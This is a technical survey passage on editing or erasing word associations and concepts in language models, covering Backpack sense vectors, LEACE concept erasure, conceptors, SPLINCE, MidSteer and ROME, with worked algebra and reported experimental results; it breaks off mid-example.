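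OSCaR is better suited to a link between two groups of words, such as occupations and genders, than to a link between just two words, such as "MacBook" and "Apple". If $v_1$ is the direction of "Apple" and $v_2$ is that of "MacBook", OSCaR gives "MacBook" the same new direction as projection does. The method differs mainly in preserving the vector's length and in moving other words. In the 60-degree example, a word halfway between the two would lose about 18 percent of its component along "Apple", which would be unwanted damage if that word were "iPad".

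### Several vectors for each word

Editing an input embedding in a transformer has unpredictable effects, because many nonlinear layers process the vector before it affects a prediction. Hewitt and colleagues designed the Backpack to avoid this. It stores $k$ sense vectors for each word $x$, written $C(x)_1, \dots, C(x)_k$, and their main models use 16. A small network computes these vectors from the word's embedding alone. To predict the word after position $i$, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

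$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(E^\top o_i)$$

The matrix $E$ holds one embedding for each word in the vocabulary. An ordinary transformer computes the weights $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ from the text so far, and they are never negative. Context therefore affects how much a sense counts, but not what it predicts. In every sentence where "MacBook" appears, its sense $\ell$ adds $\alpha$ times the dot product of the sense vector and the embedding of "Apple" to the score for "Apple".

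Nobody labels the senses in advance, so Hewitt and colleagues interpreted them after training by looking at which words each one made more likely. Sense 3 tends to predict the next piece of a common phrase, such as "cutter" after "pizza". Sense 7 holds associations of proper nouns, and for "Apple" it makes "macOS", "iCloud", "Siri" and "iOS" more likely. Having several senses helps prediction. In a smaller model with a shorter training run, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 38.6 with one sense to 26.0 with 16.

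The designers say that a word's senses encode how it helps to predict other words. They aren't dictionary meanings, so "Harry" need not have one vector for the wizard and another for the prince, and turning down a whole sense could affect both. Removing only the direction of "Potter" from every sense of "Harry" should be safer, because "Duke" and "Sussex" lose support only to the extent that their embeddings overlap with that of "Potter".

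### Taking Apple out of MacBook

The MacBook edit works in this way. Let $c$ be one sense vector of "MacBook", let $r$ and $a$ be the embeddings of "Apple" and "HP", and let $s$ be the sense vector of "Apple" with the same number as $c$. The formula as Hewitt and colleagues printed it is

$$\tilde c = c + \frac{c \cdot r}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\left(\frac{a}{\varphi} - r\right), \qquad \varphi = \frac{\lVert a \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

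The edit applies to every sense of "MacBook". It changes senses that strongly predict "Apple" a lot and doesn't change senses that are perpendicular to "Apple".

The text describes the removal as a projection, but the printed denominator doesn't produce one. Without the "HP" term, the remaining score for "Apple" is

$$\tilde c \cdot r = (c \cdot r)\left(1 - \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\right)$$

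This is zero only if $r$ and $s$ have the same length. If $\lVert s \rVert^2$ is twice $\lVert r \rVert^2$, half the score survives, and if it is half as large, the score changes sign and "MacBook" suppresses "Apple". An exact projection needs $\lVert r \rVert^2$ in the denominator, so the printed version is probably a slip. The corrected edit is

$$\tilde c = c - \frac{c \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r + \frac{c \cdot r}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a$$

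Even this version can leave part of the link, because adding "HP" may restore some of the score for "Apple". Both are computer makers, so their embeddings probably overlap. Suppose that both embeddings have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3, and that a sense gives "Apple" a score of 2 and "HP" a score of 0.6. After the corrected edit, "HP" has 2 and "Apple" has 0.6. Subtracting from $a$ its component along $r$ before adding it would leave "Apple" at exactly zero. If the aim is only to remove the link, one can drop the last term.

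The edit works in one direction, as the MacBook task requires. It changes what "MacBook" predicts but does not change the matrix $E$. The score from "Apple" to "MacBook" depends on the sense vectors of "Apple" and the embedding of "MacBook", neither of which changes. In a transformer that uses one table for both input and output, editing the row for "MacBook" would change the predictions in both directions.

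The model can still predict "Apple" after this edit. The transformer that computes the weights still takes the original embedding of "MacBook" as input, so it can give more weight to a sense of another word that makes "Apple" more likely. If "Apple" or "iPhone" appears earlier in the text, its own sense vectors still contribute to the prediction. The senses of "MacBook" may also still make "macOS" or "Siri" more likely, since projection removes only the part of those words that overlaps with "Apple". Removing a set of related terms would require projecting out the whole space that their embeddings span, which would also remove more of the meaning meant to be kept.

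The only evidence that the edit works is a handful of sample texts, with no measurements. In one, the model continues a prompt about the MacBook's form factor with "but HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". In another, HP follows up in 2000 with "a 15-year flood of HP available laptops". "HP" appears where one might expect "Apple", but the first sample could equally be about a competitor of the MacBook. A similar edit replaced the Patriots with the Colts in the vectors for Tom Brady, the American football player.

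### The pronoun test

Hewitt and colleagues measured the effect of a different edit. Sense 10 of many job titles favours the pronouns of the stereotypical gender. For "nurse", it makes "She" more likely and "himself" less likely. They put about 40 job titles into prompts such as "My CEO said that" and calculated how many times more likely the favoured pronoun was than the other one, averaged over all prompts. An unbiased model would score 1.

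| Model and edit | Bias ratio |
|---|---|
| Transformer, no edit | 7.02 |
| Transformer, gender direction projected out of the job title | 6.72 |
| Transformer, amount of projection tuned for each job | 7.02 |
| Backpack, no edit | 4.34 |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 |
| Backpack, amount of removal tuned for each job | 2.16 |

The paper's 65 percent reduction for tuned removal counts only the part of the ratio above 1. The ratio itself fell by half. In the transformer, projection had almost no effect, probably because the rest of the embedding still identified the word as "nurse" and the later layers could produce the stereotype from that. Editing embeddings can still work in current models, since Suslik and colleagues got far larger effects by removing many learned features from them instead of one direction.

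The comparison has some weaknesses. The Backpack was less biased to begin with, and its designers have no strong explanation for that. Removing sense 10 also removes its other effects. For "developer", the sense's strongest effects include making "corruption" and "HR" less likely, as well as female pronouns. The test measured only "he" and "she", so it doesn't show whether the edited model still used "developer" correctly.

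The same approach had uneven results in Chinese, where a job title usually contains several characters and each character is its own token. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, removed one sense from a single character in each title. For "soldier", the bias ratio fell from 58.13 to 21.34, while projection in a comparable transformer lowered it only from 70.32 to 55.55. For "teacher", the Backpack's ratio fell only from 4.69 to 3.65. Removing the sense from both characters of a title worked less well than removing it from one. Removing a different sense reduced the bias for "police" but didn't help with other words. A target word that spans several tokens may therefore need its own search for the right vectors.

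### Later work on sense vectors

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hand-picked edit with a short training procedure. The procedure takes one simple example of a behaviour, such as "An attribute of researchers is coldhearted", and finds about ten sense vectors, out of roughly 800,000, that contribute more to that example than to ordinary text. It then trains only those vectors. To make a word less likely, each step moves them away from that word's embedding and towards the average embedding of the model's current predictions. This resembles gradually projecting out the word's embedding and replacing it with the model's other predictions.

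One of the six tests resembles removing a word association. The edited model had to give a stereotyped attribute a probability below 0.1 percent in new, natural sentences about the same group. The original Backpack did this in 76.3 percent of cases. When the limit on added error over general text was 0.1 percent, training the selected senses raised the success rate by 7.8 points, and training the whole model raised it by 1.1. When the limit was 0.001 percent, training the selected senses raised it by 1.9 points, and training the whole model didn't raise it. Across all six tests, the average gains under the stricter limit were 4.8 points for the selected senses and 0.3 for the whole model, but most of the 4.8 came from the tests of pronoun bias and rare verb forms.

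To test whether the target word kept its meaning, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues also checked whether an edited model could still predict dictionary definitions of the groups concerned. Sense training produced larger gains than ordinary fine-tuning, but in checks of this kind across the six tests it also did more damage, except under the strictest limit, where there was almost none.

They then carried the edits over to GPT-J, a transformer about 35 times larger that has no sense vectors. At each step, they ran the small Backpack with and without its edit and added the difference to the large model's output:

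$$\log p'_{\text{large}} = \log p_{\text{large}} + \beta\,\big(\log p'_{\text{small}} - \log p_{\text{small}}\big) + \text{constant}$$

Under the strictest limit, this raised average success by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for LoRA, a method that trains small additions to GPT-J's own weights. Under the looser limits, training GPT-J directly raised the average more. On stereotypes, however, the borrowed edit did best at every limit. At the loosest, it gained 9.1 points, compared with 2.2 for full fine-tuning.

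The correction leaves GPT-J's weights unchanged, so the association returns when someone runs the model without the Backpack. The correction can also be too weak for a model with a stronger association. Suppose an edit lowers the small model's probability of "Apple" from 0.40 to 0.02 and raises the other words' probabilities in proportion. With $\beta$ equal to 1, a large model that started at 0.90 would still give "Apple" a probability of about 0.22.

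Other researchers have extended the architecture. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) applies it to systems that rank documents for a search query. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, allow the weights on senses to be negative. In a sentence about finance, the original design can give the river sense of "bank" no weight, but can't give it a negative one. In their version, such a sentence gave that sense a weight of −0.50. Suppressing a chosen sense by hand still worked, and reduced gender bias by up to 39.7 percent. Negative weights would complicate the MacBook edit, because a sense edited to favour "HP" would make "HP" less likely wherever its weight is negative. Removing an association without replacing it avoids this problem, because a score of zero stays zero whatever the weight.

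Their results also help explain why the architecture has higher perplexity than a transformer. At about 70 million parameters, perplexity was 24.60 for the original Backpack, 23.52 for the new one and 21.09 for a transformer of the same size. Most of the remaining gap arose because the sense vectors take up parameters that a transformer can use for more layers. Adding a nonlinear step before the output improved perplexity by only 0.43, and it meant that predictions could no longer be broken down exactly into senses. That breakdown is valuable for editing because it shows in advance how removing a sense will change the scores.

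Size remains the main obstacle to using any of this on current models. The model behind the MacBook samples has 170 million parameters and takes about 1.4 times as long to run as the transformer inside it. Skianis and colleagues trained theirs at up to 350 million parameters, where it still had a higher perplexity than an equally large transformer (19.96 against 18.02). All of these models were trained from scratch with sense vectors built in. Skianis and colleagues cite Cruz and Aji (2026), who try to add senses to finished models with frozen weights. They also tried to read senses directly from a trained transformer's attention weights themselves, but those vectors did worse than learned ones on every test of word meaning they ran.

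## Closed-form erasure from hidden states

Sense vectors make an edit predictable, but a model has them only if it was trained that way. In an ordinary transformer, one can edit the hidden states instead. The main closed-form method for this is least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in *LEACE*. The method computes one matrix and one constant vector from labelled examples, with no training loop.

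### Linear guardedness

A linear probe predicts a label from a hidden state $x$ by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates and adding a constant. Suppose the label $z$ is 1 when "Harry" means the wizard and 0 when it means anyone else. A probe that ignores $x$ can still guess the same value every time, such as 0.7 if 70 percent of the examples mean the wizard. The hidden states *linearly guard* the label if no linear probe has a lower expected loss (error) than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues require this for every non-negative convex loss, including squared error and log loss, which are normally used to train probes.

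They proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state, and exactly when every coordinate has zero covariance with the label. The last two conditions are the same because, if $z_j$ is 1 for examples in class $j$ and 0 for the rest,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, z_j) = P(j)\,\big(E[x_i \mid j] - E[x_i]\big)$$

Every class has a probability above zero, so the covariance vanishes only if the class mean equals the overall mean.

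Equal class means imply guardedness through Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For a convex loss, a probe's average loss within a class is therefore at least the loss from always giving its average prediction. A linear probe's average prediction depends only on the mean hidden state. If the means are equal, that prediction is the same for every class, so the probe's overall loss is at least that of a constant guess.

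A two-class probe with log loss shows why the reverse holds. Start from the best constant guess, $p = E[z]$, with all weights at zero. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$E[(p - z)\,x] = -\mathrm{Cov}(x, z)$$

If the covariance is not zero, a small step along it lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant guess.

This guarantee applies only to convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a coordinate takes the values −1, −1 and 2 for the wizard and 1, 1 and −2 for other Harrys. Both means are zero, so the coordinate guards the label. Yet a rule that assigns every negative value to the wizard is right four times out of six, although a probe trained with log loss would not find it.

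### The eraser and a worked example

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the hidden states, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, and $q = \mathrm{Cov}(x, z)$ the vector of each coordinate's covariance with the label. LEACE has three steps:

1. Whiten the hidden states by multiplying $x - \mu$ by $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$. Every direction then has variance 1, and no two directions are correlated.
2. Project the result onto the direction that covaries with the label, using $P = \dfrac{(Wq)(Wq)^\top}{\lVert Wq \rVert^2}$.
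3. Undo the whitening with $W^{+}$ and subtract the result from the original hidden state:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW(x - \mu)$$

The superscript $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists and otherwise ignores directions in which the hidden states never vary. With more than two classes, $q$ becomes a matrix with one column per class, and $P$ projects onto the space spanned by the columns of $Wq$.

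Multiplying $W^{+}PW$ by $q$ gives $q$, so the subtraction removes all covariance with the label. Many other maps do this too, but Belrose and colleagues proved that, among those that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, this one moves the hidden states least in average squared distance.

For a two-class label, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - t(x)\,q, \qquad t(x) = \frac{q^\top \Sigma^{+}(x - \mu)}{q^\top \Sigma^{+} q}$$

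The number $t(x)$ estimates how much of the concept a hidden state carries, and the eraser subtracts that multiple of $q$.

Take hidden states with only two coordinates, whose variances are 4 and 1. They have no covariance with each other, and their covariance with the label is $q = (0.4, 0.2)$. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Wq = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{+}PW = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

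The last matrix leaves $(0.4, 0.2)$ unchanged, as required. The expected squared change is the sum of the matrix's squared entries, each multiplied by the variance of the coordinate it acts on, which gives $1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5$.

Plain orthogonal projection, the method used for word embeddings, also removes the covariance. Here it subtracts the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$, and the expected squared change is 3.4.

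Both methods move a hidden state along the direction $(2, 1)$, but they estimate how far to move it in different ways. If $d = x - \mu$, projection uses $t = 2d_1 + d_2$ and LEACE uses $t = 1.25d_1 + 2.5d_2$. The first coordinate has more covariance with the label, but it also varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the label, so LEACE gives more weight to the second.

An example from *LEACE* shows the same advantage more clearly. The label is +1 or −1. The first coordinate is a random +1 or −1 unrelated to the label, and the second is the sum of the first coordinate and the label. Orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, for an expected squared change of 2. The better map replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate. This removes the label just as thoroughly, but the expected squared change is only 1, because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that came from the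 first.

### Why the older method removes too much

INLP (2020), the repeated projection that Dev and colleagues compared with OSCaR, reaches a similar goal iteratively. Each round trains a new linear probe and projects the hidden states so that the probe's weighted sums all become zero. This repeats until new probes do no better than chance.

The two-coordinate example shows why this can take many rounds. The best least-squares probe has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}q = (0.1, 0.2)$. Projecting out that direction leaves a covariance of $(0.24, -0.12)$ with the label, because the class means differ along a different direction. A second round would remove the only dimension left.

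INLP also removes more dimensions than necessary in a real model. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech classes, such as noun and verb, from the hidden states of BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts missing words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a probe still did better than always guessing the most common class.

The choice of method also changed which layer of BERT seemed to matter most. The team erased parts of speech from one layer at a time and measured how much worse BERT became at filling in missing words. With INLP, the effect was largest at layer 6. With LEACE, it was mild before layer 8 and largest at layer 11. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, similarly found that INLP introduces random modifications. The mean projection in their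 title is the orthogonal projection from the worked example, since $q$ points along the difference between the two class means.

### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't stop later layers from recomputing it from the surrounding words. Concept scrubbing therefore applies LEACE to the input of every layer. It has to fit the erasers in order, rather than all at once on the original model, because each one changes the hidden states that later layers produce. The procedure fits the first eraser, applies it, runs the layer on the erased states, fits the next eraser on the output, and repeats this up to the last layer.

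Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models, using about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and about 4 million more to test them. The table gives the models' prediction error in bits per byte of text. As a control, they erased the same number of directions as LEACE, chosen at random. The orthogonal method is a version of spectral attribute removal (SAL), which projects out the same covariance without whitening. The last column gives the error of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

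| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | Orthogonal | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
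| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions did almost no damage, so the models do depend on part-of-speech information. LEACE did less damage than the orthogonal method in every model, but after scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models still predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. Removing the link between "MacBook" and "Apple" should do far less damage, because almost every sentence depends on parts of speech. The experiment can't confirm this, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts that also measure the model's behaviour.

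LEACE can lengthen a vector. In the two-coordinate example, it turns a deviation of $(1, -2)$ into $(2.5, -1.25)$, which is 25 percent longer. At some layers of some models, the hidden states grew until the model stopped producing valid numbers. The solution was to blend the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. The blend still guards the label, because any weighted average of two matrices that cancel $q$ also cancels it.

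### Damping a concept without erasing it

Some methods only shrink the directions associated with a concept. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, studied one of them, the conceptor, a soft filter computed from the covariance matrix $R$ of hidden states that show the concept:

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}$$

Applying $I - C$ scales a direction by $1/(1 + \alpha^2\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of those states along it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the study's setting, a direction with variance 100 shrinks to 80 percent of its size. No direction shrinks to zero, so a new probe can recover the concept by using larger weights.

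The study tested this on three models and seven traits, including sycophancy and humour. It reports balanced accuracy and AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the trait above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5 on both. Newly trained probes scored 0.893 in balanced accuracy and 0.928 in AUROC both before and after the filter. LEACE lowered these scores to 0.663 and 0.730, and INLP lowered them to 0.669 and 0.752 after removing 20 dimensions. The squared change to the hidden states was about 8 percent of their variance for LEACE and 55 percent for INLP.

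LEACE didn't reach 0.5 because its guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the covariances. In this study, each eraser was computed from 120 hidden states with between 1,536 and 4,096 coordinates, then tested on different examples. An error in $q$ leaves some of the true covariance in place. An error in $\Sigma$ is less serious, because in the two-class formula (with $q$ measured from the mean) $t(q) = 1$ for any invertible $\Sigma$. A poor estimate of $\Sigma$ therefore makes the edit larger than necessary but doesn't stop it from working. An eraser for one word needs enough labelled occurrences to estimate $q$ well, but general text can supply much of the data for $\Sigma$.

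Users of conceptors often multiply the filtered result by a gain. With a gain of 2, every filter in the study enlarged all deviations from its centre by a factor of at least 1.66. Razdan and Balamurugan also generated 480 pairs of responses, one with the filter and one without, using the same centre and gain for both. The filter changed the wording in 285 pairs but had no consistent effect on how strongly the responses showed the trait. A filter meant to suppress a trait may therefore fail to do so, and only testing the filter, centre and gain together will show whether it works.

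### Probes and what the model writes

LEACE's guarantee applies to linear probes, not directly to the text a model will write. The later layers are nonlinear and may use information that no linear probe can find. Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text after applying LEACE or INLP, so their probe scores don't show whether any model became less sycophantic.

The guarantee constrains the model's output most directly if the eraser acts just before the output matrix, where next-token scores are a linear function of the hidden state. Equal class means then give every token the same average score in both classes. For example, "Potter" would score no higher, on average, after the wizard's name than after the prince's. It could still score much higher in particular sentences, and because the softmax converts scores to probabilities nonlinearly, its average probability could still differ between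 the classes.

*LEACE* reports an experiment on short biographies in which the guarantee held but an unwanted effect returned. The experiment erased gender from BERT's summary vector for each biography, then used the vectors to predict the person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Training a new classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but widened the gap to 0.158. This reversed about two thirds of the improvement, although the vectors still had equal means for both genders.

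Erasure can even work against its purpose. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, point out that a model whose hidden states no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might write toxic text more often. Their alternative changes only the hidden states of the unwanted class. They proved that the smallest change of this kind that makes the class means equal is a simple shift:

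$$s(x) = x + \mu_{\text{wanted}} - \mu_{\text{unwanted}}$$

Hidden states in the wanted class do not change. Singh and colleagues also derived a version that equalizes the two classes' covariances as well as their means. Gonen and Goldberg had found that biased words in word embeddings remained close together after projection, and this version provably reduces that clustering on average.

### Protecting a chosen task

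LEACE makes the smallest change overall, but that change may fall on something the user particularly wants to keep. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second label $y$ for a task to protect. Their method, SPLINCE, finds the smallest change that sets the covariance with the concept to zero and leaves the covariance with $y$ exactly as it was. If $s$ is the covariance between the hidden states and $y$, the matrix $A$ that the method applies must satisfy

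$$Aq = 0, \qquad As = s$$

In the two-coordinate example, suppose $s = (0.4, 0)$, so that only the first coordinate covaries with the task. LEACE changes this covariance to $(0.2, -0.1)$, which halves the useful signal and adds a spurious one. With only two coordinates, the two conditions leave a single solution:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix estimates the amount of the concept from the second coordinate alone, as $t = 5d_2$, because the first coordinate also carries the task. Protecting the task doubles the expected squared change, from 2.5 to 5.

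The change has to be larger when the concept and the task overlap more, that is, when $s$ is closer to the direction of $q$. If $s$ and $q$ point in the same direction, no matrix satisfies both conditions. For "MacBook", one could try to erase "made by Apple" while protecting the difference between laptops and phones. This would work well only if the examples include laptops and phones from several makers, so that the maker isn't correlated with the type of product.

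Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did better than earlier methods on two tests of gender bias, removing the protected attribute with minimal damage to the main task in both. The first, Bias in Bios, uses the same set of biographies used to test LEACE. The second, Winobias, tests whether a system relies on stereotypes about occupations when it decides whom a pronoun refers to. Holstege and colleagues did not test the associations of individual words.

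### Replacing one concept with another

Hewitt and colleagues replaced "Apple" with "HP" in sense vectors. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, worked out the corresponding algebra for hidden states. If $q_1$ is the covariance with the concept to remove and $q_2$ the covariance with its replacement, then for one pair of concepts their formula comes to

$$f(x) = x + t(x)\,(q_2 - q_1)$$

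Here $t(x)$ is the LEACE estimate for the first concept. The result covaries with the first label exactly as the original hidden states covaried with the second label. Setting $q_2$ to zero gives LEACE again.

The same paper compares LEACE with activation steering, which adds or subtracts a fixed direction in a model's hidden states. To remove a behaviour with steering, people usually take the difference between two class means and project it out. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that this is identical to LEACE if the hidden states have uncorrelated components with mean zero and variance 1. Otherwise, projecting out the difference changes the hidden states more than necessary.

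Steering can also swap concepts by subtracting twice the projection, and the paper derives the matching version of LEACE, $x - 2t(x)q$. Both swaps work in two directions, so turning horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. On the image generator SDXL, all the methods replaced horses with motorcycles about equally well. On requests for a motorcycle, the LEACE swap lowered the score for how well the picture matched the word from 70.7 to 53.3, but MidSteer left it at 70.7. The language model Qwen2.5-14B showed a similar pattern. When asked for a story about a motorcycle, it wrote about an old stallion named Max after ordinary steering and about a motorcycle named Racer after MidSteer.

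The results on toxicity are less clear. Gaintseva and colleagues replaced "toxicity" with "helpfulness" and measured toxicity on prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. In Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer at five times the strength the formula prescribes lowered the score from 0.371 to 0.281 without reducing helpfulness, while the LEACE swap never got below 0.339. At the prescribed strength, MidSteer raised toxicity slightly, to 0.388. In Qwen2.5-14B, toxicity was above its original level at three of the five strengths tested. The formula gives the smallest edit for a given change in covariance, but experiments are still needed to show how that change affects behaviour.

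The team used 1,000 prompts per concept to estimate each $q$ and 50,000 general prompts to estimate $\Sigma$, which took under half an hour for Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-2-7B, using more than about 5,000 general prompts made little difference. The edit is a matrix and a constant, so one can merge it into the weights of the layer before it, and the edited model runs as fast as the original.

### Erasing one sense of one word

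Using these methods on a word association requires labels for the occurrences of one word and a choice of where to apply the eraser. The experiments above tested neither step, so what follows is based only on the algebra.

For "Harry", one would collect sentences, label each occurrence as the wizard or someone else, and record the hidden state at the name. Middle layers are the natural place to start, because early layers barely separate a word's senses. The fitting set should exclude sentences where nothing before the name indicates which Harry it is.

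Applying LEACE to these labels has an unwelcome effect, because it moves both class means to the overall mean. If 90 percent of the examples are about the wizard, the average hidden state for the prince ends up 90 percent of the way towards the wizard's. The two senses become linearly indistinguishable, but "Prince Harry" might evoke Hogwarts more than it did before. The remedy is to replace $\mu$ in the formula with $\mu_0$, the mean for the other Harrys:

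$$r_0(x) = x - W^{+}PW(x - \mu_0)$$

The covariance with the label is still zero, because adding a constant doesn't affect a covariance. The wizard's average now moves all the way to the average of the other Harrys, which doesn't change. Individual occurrences of "Prince Harry" still change somewhat, because $t(x)$ isn't zero for all of them.

The shift from Singh and colleagues avoids even that, but it requires knowing at run time which Harry each occurrence means. A reliable label makes small edits possible. When the label is known for every example, a version of the method in *LEACE* lowers the expected squared change from 2.5 to 0.8 in the two-coordinate example with equally large classes. For "Harry", a classifier would have to supply the label, and each of its mistakes would either leave the association in place or damage another sense.

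"MacBook" needs different labels, because it has no second common sense. Labelling "MacBook" against "laptop" would erase everything that distinguishes the two words, including price and design. It would be better to label many products by whether Apple makes them, with phones, laptops and watches on both sides. The eraser would then act only on "MacBook". However, the equal-means guarantee applies to the products as a group, so "MacBook" itself could keep some of its link to Apple or shift too far the other way.

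The eraser is easy to build into the weights, but it would then act on every token, including "iPhone". Applying it only at "MacBook" protects other words but requires an extra step that checks each token, and anyone who has the weights can leave that step out. If a tokenizer splits the word, it makes the most sense to apply the eraser at the last piece, because Geva and colleagues found that information about a subject builds up there.

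The choice of layer also matters more when the eraser acts on one word. If it acts after the upper attention heads have copied "Apple" to later positions, those copies remain. If it acts very early, later layers can add Apple back. Erasing at each layer in turn, as in concept scrubbing, would deal with both problems but would change the word's other meanings more.

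## Locate-and-edit methods used for removal

A locate-and-edit method changes a model's weights in a way that mainly affects one word, unlike an eraser built into the weights. It first looks for the layers that recall a fact, then edits a weight matrix in those layers. The best-known such method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME replaces facts, so using it for removal takes some adaptation.

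### Causal tracing

The designers of ROME chose where to edit by causal tracing, which measures how much a single hidden state contributes to a correct answer. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they recorded every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model could no longer tell which building the prompt was about.
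3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run.

The effect of the hidden state at token $i$ and layer $\ell$ is the probability it recovers:

$$\mathrm{IE} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}, \text{clean } x_i^{\ell}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. At the same token, restoring only MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6. Restoring hidden states at the end of the prompt also recovered some of the probability, as expected.

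A further test held the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Restoring a hidden state in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so those layers contribute to the answer mostly through the MLPs above them. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' account of recall.

### Keys, values and the rank-one update

In ROME's interpretation of an MLP layer, the intermediate vector $k = \sigma(W_I(\dots))$ is a key and the output $v = W_F k$ is a value. The matrix $W_F$, written $W$ from here on, therefore acts as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. The key at "MacBook" identifies the subject, and the value adds the information the layer stores about it.

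If the columns of $K$ are the existing keys and those of $V$ are their values, ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that gives one key a new value and disturbs the others as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

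- $k_*$ is the key of the target word. ROME averages it over about 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens placed in front of the word.
- $v_*$ is the value that the layer should return for that key.
- $C = KK^\top$ records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction among the keys. ROME estimates it from Wikipedia.
- $\Lambda$ is the required change in the output, scaled so that $k_*$ receives exactly that change.

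The update is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it has rank one. The update has a closed form once $v_*$ is known, but ROME finds $v_*$ by gradient descent. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when that vector replaces the MLP output at the subject's last token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The MacBook is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

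The ROME paper tested single edits in GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements. After editing, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 100.0 percent of cases on the edited prompt and in 96.4 percent on paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the old answer was more likely than the new one in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered this figure to 40.4 percent.

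### When an edit reaches another sense

The edit also changes the output for every other key $k$ that overlaps with $k_*$. The formula gives the size of the change exactly:

$$(\hat W - W)k = s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The number $s(k)$ is the share of the intended change that reaches $k$. Take keys with two coordinates, and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

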